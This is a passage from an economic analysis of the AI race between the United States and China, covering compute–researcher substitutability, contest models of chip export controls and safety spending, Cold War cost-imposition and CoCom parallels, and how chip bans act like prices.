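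Before solving the model in his paper, Hausken discards the more expensive of any two inputs with the same exponent. This is right when the exponent is 1 and the inputs have equal impact. But when the exponent is below 1, his own conditions for the best choice imply that a side should buy some of both.

A laboratory can't develop AI without computing, so the additive model poorly describes chips and engineers as a whole. It fits narrower choices better, such as between two brands of chip that can run the same software.

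### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

σ could plausibly be above or below 1. Better researchers can design experiments more carefully, choose more promising ones and learn from small trials, all of which saves computing. But somebody eventually has to test each idea, and a convincing test may need a lot of computing however clever the idea is.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) used early data on 151 computer-vision models and concluded that a competitive research sector using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research. That suggests a large weight on computing, but it doesn't settle σ, which measures how easily people can replace computing.

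Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for leading AI laboratories to find out whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. If computing and research labour are complements, a fixed stock of chips would limit progress even if a huge number of AI systems did research. How a country with few chips and many engineers should spend its money also depends on σ.

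Their method relies on how laboratories respond to prices. If a laboratory minimises its costs, then

$$\ln\frac{\text{research computing}}{\text{staff}} = \sigma \ln\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of computing}} + \text{constant}$$

So σ is the slope of a line that relates computing per employee to relative prices. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year between 2014 and 2024. The laboratories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu gave each laboratory its own constant to allow for lasting differences between them.

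The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for doubts about the data. This would make computing and researchers strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments rather than raw computing. They measured computing by the number of training runs near the size of the best current model that it could support, because realistic experiments grow with the best models. In practice, this meant adding the computing used for training to the equation. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

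The two versions differ on which input became cheaper. Over the decade, laboratories shifted their spending from wages to computing. The first version uses the price of a given amount of computing, which fell steeply relative to wages. Laboratories were therefore shifting their spending to the input that had become cheaper, as they would if σ were above 1. The second version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew so fast. By that measure, computing had become the more expensive input, and a shift towards it is what we would expect if σ were below 1.

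Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt each version. If the first were correct, adding training computing to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. The second relies on worse data. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant. Research computing is then always a third of training computing, which is already in the equation, so the second estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

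The ratio is also in doubt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about 10 per cent of this went on the final training runs of released models. The two figures may define training differently. An error in the ratio would not bias σ if the true ratio stayed constant, because the constant in the equation absorbs the error, but it would if the true ratio changed over the years.

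Other data are weak too. The staff numbers include people who do no research. Wages come from financial statements only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and most of the missing wages were filled in from job advertisements and salary websites. The chips each laboratory used in each year also had to be guessed. DeepSeek, the only Chinese laboratory, has only two years of data. With so few laboratories, the standard errors are unreliable as well.

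Whitfill and Wu report that the first version gives qualitatively similar results under all their checks. For the specialisation rule, however, the differences matter. The last column shows how much of its budget B should spend on chips in the earlier example, where they cost it 3:

| Data used in the first version | Estimated σ | Chip share of B's budget |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | 15% |
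| Without 2024 | 2.64 | 14% |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | 19% |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 37% |
| Price of computing calculated differently | 0.89 | 53% |

The last estimate is below 1, which reverses the advice about where to spend, but it is also close enough to 1 to be consistent with the multiplicative formula. In the second version, the estimates stay near or below zero in every check.

Even a precise σ from these data would describe only research, and a laboratory also needs computing to train its final models and serve its users. In the second version, a laboratory with a third of its rival's computing can run as many near-frontier experiments if its models are also a third of the size. It could then discover better algorithms as quickly as its rival, but would have to apply them to smaller models.

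### Evidence from 2026

Later work has not produced a better estimate. The September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's earlier findings "inconclusive". A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still cited Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that computing for experiments is a strong complement to research labour, and left a full treatment to future research.

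Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *TasteVal*. They asked AI models and 24 human experts to design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems and interpret the results. A separate AI system wrote all the code, so only research judgement differed. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

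So better judgement can save a lot of computing, at least on small problems with quick feedback. This supports the first half of the argument for substitution but doesn't measure σ. Jaffe and Sherburn compared better researchers with worse ones, while σ concerns having more of them. Their experiments also ran one after another on a single chip, so the saving is in time. A laboratory that reaches a result in half the time with one chip can't necessarily reach it in the original time with half a chip.

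Their study also raises a problem for older data. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025, so they count only people as research labour. Opus 5.5, which runs on chips, did its part of the work at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. If AI systems take over more of the engineers' work, a country with cheap engineers loses some of its advantage, and a higher chip price raises the cost of research labour as well as experiments.

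Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to measure σ directly. The best would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing, but this is expensive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes randomised computing budgets. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

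Such a survey could rule out a σ near 0 but would probably not show whether σ is above or below 1. For side A in the example, which has one chip per engineer, doubling the engineers raises composite effort by 47 per cent if σ is 2.58, by 41 per cent if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is near 0. Few managers could tell a 47 per cent rise from a 41 per cent one. Asking about ten times as many engineers would make the difference easier to detect, since composite effort would rise 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58 and 3.2-fold if it is 1, but managers have less experience on which to base an answer.

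Comparing the budget shares of American and Chinese laboratories could test the multiplicative formula and also give an estimate of σ, but a shortage of chips would distort the estimate. In the earlier rationing example, which assumes that σ is 1, a comparison at list prices would give about 2.6. The test works only if both sides can buy the inputs freely or if there is a good estimate of the virtual price.

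### Choosing a budget without knowing σ

The evidence can't yet show whether a side should spend more on its cheap input or on its dear one. It can't even rule out a σ of about 1, at which both sides should divide their budgets alike. But a wrong guess is much more costly in one direction than in the other. Suppose B has a budget of 120 and still pays 3 for a chip and 1 for an engineer. Its composite effort is then:

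| Share of budget spent on chips | If σ is 2.58 | If σ is near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 42.9 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 37.9 | 20.0 |
| 60% | 35.2 | 24.0 |
| 75% | 30.0 | 30.0 |

If B expects engineers to substitute for chips and spends only 15 per cent of its budget on chips, it loses four-fifths of its possible composite effort when σ turns out to be near 0, because most of its engineers have no chips to run experiments on. If it instead spends 75 per cent on chips and σ is 2.58, it loses 30 per cent. If it spends about 60 per cent on chips, it loses roughly a fifth in either case.

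A σ near 0 is an extreme assumption, and weaker complementarity would harm B less. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case, corresponding to a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold with no additional computing. At that value, B should spend 55 per cent of its budget on chips, close to the multiplicative formula's even split. Unless B has good evidence that engineers can replace chips, it should spend at least half its budget on chips, even though it buys them at a disadvantage.

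## Whether a higher chip price slows the race, and what it does to safety spending

A difference in chip prices affects how hard both sides compete as well as who is likely to win. More expensive chips may not slow the race if they bring the leader back within its rival's reach, because a closer race gives both sides more reason to spend.

### Spending is highest when the odds are even

In the equilibrium found earlier, each side spends $\alpha v\,p_A p_B$. The product $p_A p_B$ is largest when each side has an even chance of winning, so total spending peaks when the two sides are equally strong overall. Arbatskaya and Mialon add that the sides' combined payoff is lowest at that point.

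In the example with chips, engineers and energy, B starts as the favourite because its engineers and energy are cheaper. Raising B's chip price first evens up the race and then makes it one-sided again, with A ahead:

| B's chip price | Spending by each side | A's chance of winning | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no wedge) | 24.5 | 43% | 18.3 | 32.7 |
| 1.78 | 25.0 | 50% | 25.0 | 25.0 |
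| 3 | 24.6 | 56% | 31.9 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 20.9 | 70% | 49.4 | 8.8 |

Spending peaks at a chip price of 1.78 and returns to its starting level only at about 3.2. Any increase in the chip price for the weaker side alone reduces spending. If B could triple the price that A pays for chips, A's chance of winning would fall from 43 to 30 per cent, and each side would spend 21.1.

Spending changes little while the race is fairly close. Each side spends 25 at even odds, 24 when the favourite has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and 21 when it has a 70 per cent chance. Spending is much lower only when the race is very one-sided, falling to 9 each when the favourite's chance is 90 per cent.

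A gains and B loses whenever B's chip price rises. When the price rises to 1.78, B loses slightly more than A gains, because both sides spend more on competing. At a price of 10, A has gained 31.1 and B has lost 23.9, because both spend less on competing. These payoffs exclude the cost of enforcing the controls and any revenue from a tax on chips.

The stronger side here is the one more likely to win, which may not be the one with cheaper inputs. In the earlier variant where A values the prize twice as highly as B, A is the favourite from the start. Tripling B's chip price cuts A's spending from 48 to 40 and B's from 24 to 20. The model implies that tighter chip controls reduce spending on both sides if the United States is already ahead.

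### More spending can buy less research

A higher chip price for B slows research even where it raises spending. When the price rises to 1.78, both sides spend 2 per cent more, but B's composite effort falls by 24 per cent while A's rises by 2 per cent, and total effort falls by 13 per cent. At a price of 10, total effort is 48 per cent below its starting level.

With α = 1, total composite effort equals the prize divided by the sum of the two sides' unit costs of composite effort, so any price rise for either side reduces it. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) gives the same formula for a contest with one input. Doubling the chip price for both sides leaves spending and the odds unchanged but cuts each side's composite effort by 29 per cent.

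The balance result is less secure. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) gives the usual view that unequal abilities often lead to low effort. Drugov and Ryvkin show that the effect of inequality depends on the contest success function and on how the inequality arises. In one of their examples, luck adds a random amount to each side's effort, and total effort is lowest when the sides are equal.

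Studies of sport found that competitors did worse against a superstar in golf and chess, but better in sprinting and swimming. A closer AI race might therefore not increase spending. It is safer to conclude that higher chip prices reduce research, at least as long as budgets don't rise much in response.

### An agreement to limit chips on both sides

Arbatskaya and Mialon also consider a common cap on one input. Suppose A and B agree, before any export controls, to use one unit of chips each instead of 12.2. Both pay the same price for chips, so the cap leaves the odds unchanged and saves each side 11.2. A's payoff rises from 18.3 to 29.6 and B's from 32.7 to 43.9.

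Both sides gain from such a cap if neither has a large advantage in the capped input. A side with a large advantage prefers to keep using it. When export controls triple B's chip price, A gets 31.9 from racing and 29.6 under the cap, so it would refuse the cap. In this example, A starts to prefer racing when B's chip price passes about 2.5. Export controls can therefore remove the stronger side's reason to negotiate.

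A cap on one input can also raise effort in the others. Arbatskaya and Mialon find that this happens if the cap makes the contest more even. If B's chip price is 10, each side spends 10.4 on engineers and energy without a cap and 12.2 with one. When both pay the same for chips, the cap does not raise this spending.

Even when both sides gain from the agreement, each has a reason to break it. If A keeps to one unit of chips and B secretly buys 8.2, B's chance of winning rises from 57 to 79 per cent and its payoff from 43.9 to 58.8, while A's payoff falls to 7.5. Cheating is most attractive when the prize is large, the input is cheap and strongly affects who wins, the cap is tight, and the rest of the contest is close. In this example, any cap below the 12.2 units that both sides would otherwise buy gives both a reason to cheat.

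A control aimed at one side is easier to introduce than a common cap because it doesn't need that side's consent. But it helps A at B's expense, whereas a common cap helps both if they comply with it.

The calculation covers a single round of choices, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. They share a risk of disaster if capabilities get ahead of safety. In the simplest equilibria, where firms respond only to the current state of the race, racing is the only outcome when the risk is low. At intermediate risk the firms may either race or hold back together, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm sees its rival's new capabilities only after a delay. Development has no direct cost in this model, so chip prices are not part of it.

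Where restraint needs an agreement, monitoring has to make cheating unattractive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that holds only if the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains. In an illustrative calibration, the pause can last 18.9 months. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats catches up faster and its rival has less time to respond. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months.

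In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind a paused leader needs 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing as the leader. Deterring the follower in the second case takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. By widening the gap in computing, chip controls could make an agreement easier to police, but they could also make the leader less willing to sign one.

### Dividing computing between performance and safety

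So far, all research effort has gone into winning. A laboratory can also use its chips to make its systems safer, and a change in the chip price may alter how much it does so. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this choice. Their competitors buy a single input, computing, and divide it between performance and safety. If competitor $i$ uses $X_{P,i}$ units for performance and $X_{S,i}$ for safety, it achieves

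$$P_i = g\,X_{P,i}^{\,b}, \qquad S_i = f\,X_{S,i}^{\,a}\,P_i^{-h}$$

The constants $g$ and $f$ measure productivity, and $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more computing. The number $h$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

Performance determines the odds through Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1. $S_i$ gives the odds that competitor $i$ does not cause a disaster, so $S_i = 9$ means a 10 per cent risk. In the main version either competitor can cause one, and in another version only the winner can. A disaster cancels the prize and imposes a cost on everyone. With two competitors, the main version gives

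$$u_i = Q\,\frac{P_i}{P_A+P_B} - (1-Q)\,D_i - r_i\,(X_{P,i}+X_{S,i}), \qquad Q = \frac{S_A}{1+S_A}\times\frac{S_B}{1+S_B}$$

where $Q$ is the chance of avoiding disaster, $D_i$ is what a disaster costs competitor $i$, and $r_i$ is the price it pays for computing. The prize is worth 1. Everyone knows everyone else's prices and abilities, all choose at once, and nobody can leave the race.

The model has no convenient algebraic solution, so Jensen and colleagues find equilibria by computer. They start from a guess, calculate each competitor's best choice against the other's previous one, and repeat until the choices stop changing. They accept a claim if it holds for every set of parameters they try, though they acknowledge that this is not a mathematical proof.

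### Cheaper computing can raise or lower the risk

The paper's first claim is that when identical competitors pay the same price for computing, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if $h$ is greater than $a/b$ and less likely if $h$ is smaller. The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but its equations and graph support the version given here.

Suppose a laboratory gets four times as much computing and splits it between safety and performance in the same proportions as before, with $a$ and $b$ both ½. If $h$ is also ½, $S$ rises by 41 per cent. If $h$ is 1.5, $S$ falls by 29 per cent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

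The following equilibria use $a = b = ½$, $f = 10$ and $g = 1$. In a disaster, each side loses as much as the prize is worth. All the numbers are invented.

| Price of computing | Risk of disaster if h = 0.5 | Risk of disaster if h = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 for both sides | 19.0% | 13.7% |
| 0.24 for both sides | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.08 for A, 0.24 for B | 20.4% | 12.7% |

Only the change within each column matters, because changing $h$ also changes how productive safety work is, so the levels can't be compared across the two columns. Tripling B's price alone moves the risk in the same direction as tripling both prices, but by less. With $h$ at 0.5, A becomes slightly safer, but B's risk of causing a disaster rises from 10 to 12 per cent. With $h$ at 1.5, both become safer.

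Halving A's costs no longer has the same effect as doubling B's, because safety depends on how much computing each side uses as well as on the ratio of the two amounts.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one competitor can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, provided that disasters harm the competitors. The subsidised competitor's rivals can barely compete, so it can spend its cheap computing on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk. The result also assumes that the prize is fixed. If better performance is valuable in itself, the subsidised competitor has a reason to keep improving performance even without a serious rival.

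### Which side should get the cheaper computing

If one competitor is better at turning computing into performance, the best target for a subsidy depends on $h$. When $h$ is low, as in the main version, subsidising the more productive side leaves its rival further behind, and the rival neglects safety to keep up, so subsidising the less productive side is better for safety. When $h$ is high, subsidising the more productive side is better because its larger lead reduces the pressure on it to neglect safety. When $h$ is higher still, no subsidy is best in the simulations.

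Helping the more cautious side can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues find that when one side thinks safety is expensive and the other thinks it is cheap, subsidising the first is reliably better only if their beliefs differ greatly and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the sides instead differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less cautious one is often safer, because the cautious one sacrifices less safety when it falls behind. So believing that a rival is reckless is not enough to conclude that making its chips more expensive would reduce the risk.

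### What later work adds

These conclusions depend on parameters that nobody has measured for frontier AI, above all $h$. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety results improve with more computing power on some benchmarks, but this evidence concerns $a$ and does little to show how much harder it is to make more capable systems safe. Later work does not appear to have tested their claims about prices. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similarly mixed result in another model, where more resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence sooner but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on market size.

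The model also leaves out the chips that serve customers. Moving some of them to safety research could ease the trade-off between performance and safety. In the scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), doing this, especially early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without slowing capability research. A laboratory facing higher chip prices could likewise protect its safety work by serving fewer customers, though it would lose revenue.

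In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a participant 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but increased the risk of a private setback. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

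This result fits the idea that a wedge could make the disadvantaged side less careful. But it came from an exploratory analysis, done after the data failed to support the preregistered hypotheses, and the statistical evidence for the effect of position was weak. The rival's last move predicted choices better, with participants more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. If laboratories behave the same way, a control that makes B less careful could do the same to A, even though A is ahead.

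## The Cold War contest between American technology and Soviet manpower

The United States and the Soviet Union also paid different prices for technology and manpower. American industry was strong in electronics, while the Soviet Union could fill its army with conscripts who earned a few roubles a month. *Future Weapons Technology*, by Friedman and Roche, describes how the United States responded by developing very high-quality weapons, above all through micro-electronics, to make up for the larger number of Soviet ones.

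### Marshall's framework

In 1972 Andrew Marshall, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, asked how America should compete over decades with limited money. RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), a German translation of his report's summary, argues that the arms race would continue whatever the arms-control talks achieved, and that America could no longer lead in every technology it thought important because the Soviet Union was catching up in military research. America therefore had to decide where to stay ahead and where it could most profitably let the Soviets lead, then steer the competition towards fields where it had an advantage and they had difficulties. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990), a review for the Pentagon, explains that America aimed to reach its goals more cheaply than the Soviet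 Union could reach its own.

Marshall's advice was broader than buying relatively more of the input in which one has a comparative advantage. The contest models take the inputs and their weights as given, and each side decides only how much of each input to buy. Marshall wanted planners to choose the fields of competition too. Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, likewise compared the Defense Department to a firm that must decide what to produce as well as how to produce it at the lowest cost.

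Marshall also thought that America could probably force the Soviet Union to spend more in certain fields, leaving it less for weapons that threatened America more. Strategists call this cost imposition. Suppose America spends $10 billion on bombers, and the Soviet Union, whose military budget is fixed, responds by moving $15 billion from missiles to air defences. America gains if losing $15 billion worth of missiles hurts the Soviet Union more than giving up $10 billion worth of other weapons hurts America.

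The Soviet Union could also impose costs on America. Marshall's example was weapons that can destroy hardened targets, such as protected missile silos. If the Soviets built them and America did not, America would have to pay for countermeasures or scrap the threatened systems, while the Soviets might avoid such costs.

Cost imposition works only if the rival responds as predicted, and Marshall doubted that the Soviet Union responded like a player in a contest model. In the summary published by RAND, he dismissed the usual theories of a tight link between American and Soviet forces as demonstrably false or highly doubtful. He thought both sides' forces developed slowly, through decisions by many organisations with conflicting aims.

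Soviet history and military organisation could make Soviet behaviour predictable. Balzer (2024) recounts that Marshall and his colleague Joseph Loftus thought the German invasion had left the Soviets inclined to spend heavily on air defence. The Soviets also had a separate air-defence service with great influence in the military. American planners could therefore hope that new bombers would prompt a large response, even if air defence was a poor use of Soviet money.

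### Did American bombers impose the cost?

Bombers became the standard example of cost imposition. Ekman (2014), in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used the idea in 1966 to help justify buying them. To protect a border of about 12,000 miles, the Soviet Union fielded more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft, many of which were useful only for interception. According to Foreign Policy (2012), Andrew Krepinevich and two colleagues concluded that the American B-1 bomber had drawn Soviet money into air defence at the expense of offensive forces.

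The cost comparison is less clear. Ekman cites an estimate of $120 billion for the Soviet missiles and calculates that the American bombers and their tanker aircraft cost about $128 billion to buy. The Soviet figure excludes radars, guns and interceptors, while the American one excludes crews, bases, operations and later improvements. Equal spending would also have been a heavier burden on the smaller Soviet economy. Ekman calls the strategy a qualified success, pending better evidence, and quotes another author's remark that nobody had done a detailed case study of the interaction, particularly one using Russian sources.

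Even complete accounts would not show how much of the Soviet spending America had caused. Ekman concedes that the Soviet Union might have built its air defences anyway, because the air-defence command was powerful and wanted them. The timing supports this doubt, since Moscow already had a ring of anti-aircraft missiles in the mid-1950s, a decade before McNamara made his argument. If the Soviet Union would have spent 10 of the 15 in the earlier example anyway, the bombers added only 5 to its costs, half of what America paid for them. But if America would have bought the bombers anyway to deter an attack, it imposed that 5 at no extra cost to itself. American factories had finished building the B-47 and the B-52, both in Ekman's total, before 1966.

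Soviet spending on air defence also produced results. According to RAND's *Soviet strategic air defense*, thirty years of work had produced systems with a good chance of engaging low-flying bombers that were not particularly hard to see on radar. The defences had also become more important to Soviet plans for a conventional war in Europe.

Stealth aircraft threatened to make much of this equipment obsolete. The Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* suggested that countering them could cost Moscow tens of billions of roubles. But by then civilian analysts close to Mikhail Gorbachev were attacking the idea of strategic air defence. If they had won the argument, new American bombers would have cost the Soviet Union little, because it would have accepted being vulnerable to them.

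The approach became formal policy only in 1986, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger made "competitive strategies" a major theme at the Pentagon, and Andre reports that the initiative had essentially stopped functioning by January 1989. The bomber example is therefore mostly a later interpretation of purchases that both sides made for several reasons. Claims that export controls have forced China to waste money on its own chips need the same checks: how much China would have spent anyway, and how useful the results are.

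### Comparing budgets when prices differ

Another problem with the $120 billion estimate is that the Soviet Union did not pay for its missiles in dollars. The official exchange rate was little help because Moscow set it by decree. American analysts instead used dollar costing, which the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Defense Spending* describes as working out what it would cost to reproduce the Soviet military programmes. *The Reagan Defense Budget*, also from the Heritage Foundation, gave a dollar-cost estimate of total Soviet defence spending that was 50 per cent above American spending.

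Dollar estimates of Soviet military spending value a Soviet conscript at the pay of an American soldier. When America ended conscription in 1973 and raised pay to attract volunteers, measured Soviet spending rose too, although nothing had changed in the Soviet Union. Valuing American forces in roubles instead makes American spending look larger, because it puts a high Soviet price on the advanced equipment that America had in abundance.

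A two-input example shows how large the difference can be. America pays 2 for a unit of equipment and 4 for a soldier, while the Soviet Union pays 6 for a unit of equipment and 2 for a soldier. Each country spends 120, half on equipment and half on soldiers. Each input has a weight of ½, and one rouble exchanges for one dollar.

| | America | Soviet Union | Soviet total relative to American |
|---|---|---|---|
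| Units of equipment | 30 | 10 | |
| Soldiers | 15 | 30 | |
| Budget at the exchange rate | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| Value at American prices | 120 | 140 | 117% |
| Value at Soviet prices | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| Composite effort | 21.2 | 17.3 | 82% |

Each side looks stronger when measured at its rival's prices, because it has bought more of what is cheap at home, and those things are expensive at the rival's prices. In this example, the dollar comparison makes the Soviet effort look larger than the American effort, although it is smaller.

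In a series of articles that began in 1980, the economist Franklyn Holzman criticised the CIA's dollar comparisons of Soviet and American military spending. Those comparisons put Soviet spending about 50 per cent above American spending, while the CIA's rouble comparison put it about 30 per cent above. Holzman argued that the true rouble figure would favour the Soviet Union much less. The CIA priced American equipment in roubles using what Soviet industry charged for things it could make. But Soviet industry could not have made some of the most advanced American equipment, or could have done so only at enormous cost. Holzman also objected to comparing the two countries alone, since America had richer allies and the Soviet Union kept part of its forces facing China.

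Even better price data would not have fully captured the burden of Soviet defence. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* explains that market prices measure this burden only if the economy is in equilibrium, so that giving up a dollar's worth of defence frees the resources to make a dollar's worth of something else. Soviet planners set most prices, and the state set conscripts' pay. A conscript cost the army very little, but the economy lost a young worker for two years or more. A rouble budget therefore understated the economic burden of Soviet military manpower.

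### What this means for AI budgets

One remedy is a military purchasing-power parity, an exchange rate at which two defence budgets would buy the same amount of military inputs. The economist Peter Robertson has recently estimated such rates by comparing the prices of personnel, operations and equipment separately and weighting them by their importance in military budgets. At these rates, China's defence budget is considerably larger relative to America's than at market exchange rates, largely because Chinese personnel cost less.

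In the example, equipment costs the Soviet Union three times as much as it costs America, and soldiers cost it half as much. With equal weights, the overall Soviet price level is √(3 × ½), or about 1.22, times America's. The Soviet budget of 120 therefore buys as much composite effort as 98 does in America. In the contest model, the Soviet side's overall strength, Θ, is the inverse of 1.22, or 0.82. The same calculation therefore gives both the right exchange rate for the two budgets and the odds when both sides spend the same.

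The prices also match the earlier variant of the AI example in which side B pays 6 for computing and 2 for an engineer. If B stands for China, A wins 55 per cent of the time, even though the two AI budgets are equal at the exchange rate and China's is 17 per cent larger when we value its engineers and chips at American prices.

Dollar comparisons also understate the effect of export controls. Suppose controls double B's price of computing to 12. B can now buy only 5 units, and its composite effort falls by 29 per cent. Its budget is still 120, though, and the value of its inputs at American prices falls by only 7 per cent, from 140 to 130. Most of that value comes from engineers, who are expensive at American prices, while the lost computing counts for little because computing is cheap in America.

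A fair comparison would need at least the wages of equally productive researchers and the price of a given amount of computing in each country, along with the influence weights, which have not been measured. If computing has a weight of ¼ and engineers ¾, and both sides divide their budgets accordingly, B's overall price level falls from 1.22 to 0.78 times A's. B's budget of 120 is then worth 153 in A's money instead of 98. Without the weights, an analyst cannot tell which research effort is larger, even with perfect data on budgets and prices.

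Holzman's point about equipment that Soviet industry could not make also applies to AI. If Chinese laboratories cannot buy a chip freely, its list price in yuan is a poor measure of how scarce it is for them. The comparison should use the virtual price instead.

### CoCom and Soviet computers

America and its allies also restricted the Soviet Union's access to advanced equipment. From 1950 to 1994, they coordinated their export bans through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, including powerful computers, and any member could veto an exception.

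*Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) estimates that by 1990 the Cold War blocs increased trade within each bloc in dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian uses, by as much as a 40 per cent subsidy would have. This estimate averages over many kinds of goods and reflects all the reasons allies traded with each other, so it is not the price equivalent of CoCom's ban on computers. For the most powerful machines, which the Soviet Union often could not buy legally at any price, the equivalent was probably much higher.

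Soviet computing fell behind American computing. The BESM-6, the best-known Soviet scientific computer, went into production in 1968 and performed about a million operations a second. The American CDC 6600, which customers had been using since the mid-1960s, was roughly three times as fast. In the late 1960s, the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, partly because the copies could run the large stock of existing System/360 software. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

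It is hard to say how much of this CoCom caused. Competing Soviet ministries developed incompatible machines, and the planning system rewarded factories more for the number of computers they produced than for reliability or service. The embargo was also incomplete, since Western companies sold the Soviet Union some computers legally and smugglers supplied others. The Soviet Union would probably have lagged even without CoCom, though perhaps by less, especially in the fastest machines.

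### Whether mathematicians made up for the machines

The Soviet Union had many excellent mathematicians, and they sometimes made up for a lack of computing power. For the first Soviet thermonuclear bomb, tested in 1953, a group under Andrei Tikhonov divided large numerical calculations among people with desk calculators. In a chess match played by telegraph in 1966 and 1967, a program written by Moscow mathematicians beat an American one with two wins and two draws, despite running on a much slower computer.

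Chess was a favourable case because a better search method can greatly reduce the number of positions a program must examine. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly found that better research judgement saves computing on small AI problems. Hardware still mattered in chess. Kaissa, a successor to the Moscow program, won the first world computer chess championship in 1974 on a British-made machine. An American program running on a Control Data supercomputer won the title in 1977.

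Mathematicians were a poorer substitute for computing power in other work, such as weather forecasting. A forecast needs many calculations in a short time, and a cleverer method can only partly reduce the number. In 1977 the Soviet Union tried to buy a Control Data Cyber 76 for weather forecasting, but the Carter administration blocked the sale.

Soviet spending also suggests that σ, the elasticity of substitution between mathematicians and computers, was below 1. If mathematicians had been good substitutes for computers, a government with many mathematicians and few computers could have saved money by relying on the mathematicians. Instead, the Soviet government put great effort into copying, buying and smuggling computers. This evidence is weak because the Soviet state did not buy at market prices, and it also wanted computers for accounting and factory control, where research mathematicians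 would have been of little use.

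## Chip bans, smuggling and rented chips from 2022 to 2026

Chinese laboratories have had more ways around American controls than the Soviet Union, which often could not buy the fastest Western computers. Since 2022 they have bought smuggled chips, rented chips in foreign data centres and used Chinese chips. These options all cost more, or give less for the money, than buying freely from Nvidia would, so the ban affects the laboratories much as a higher price would.

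### How a ban becomes a price

A buyer shut out of the legal market turns to the cheapest remaining route, after allowing for quality. If that route can't supply enough, the buyer adds the next cheapest. Suppose side B can rent 3 units of computing abroad at 1.2 each and get 4 more from domestic chips at 2 each, while smuggled chips cost 3 per unit. If B wants 8 units, it has to smuggle the eighth at a cost of 3, and the average cost per unit is about 1.8.

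The price equivalent of a ban is the tax that would cut the rival's purchases as much as the ban does. Suppose the rival, B, would buy 12 chips at a price of 1, but smugglers can bring in only 4 after a ban. Under the multiplicative formula, B still spends 12 on chips, so it bids the price up to 3. A tax of 2 per chip on legal sales would also have cut its purchases to 4, so the ban is equivalent to a 200 per cent tax.

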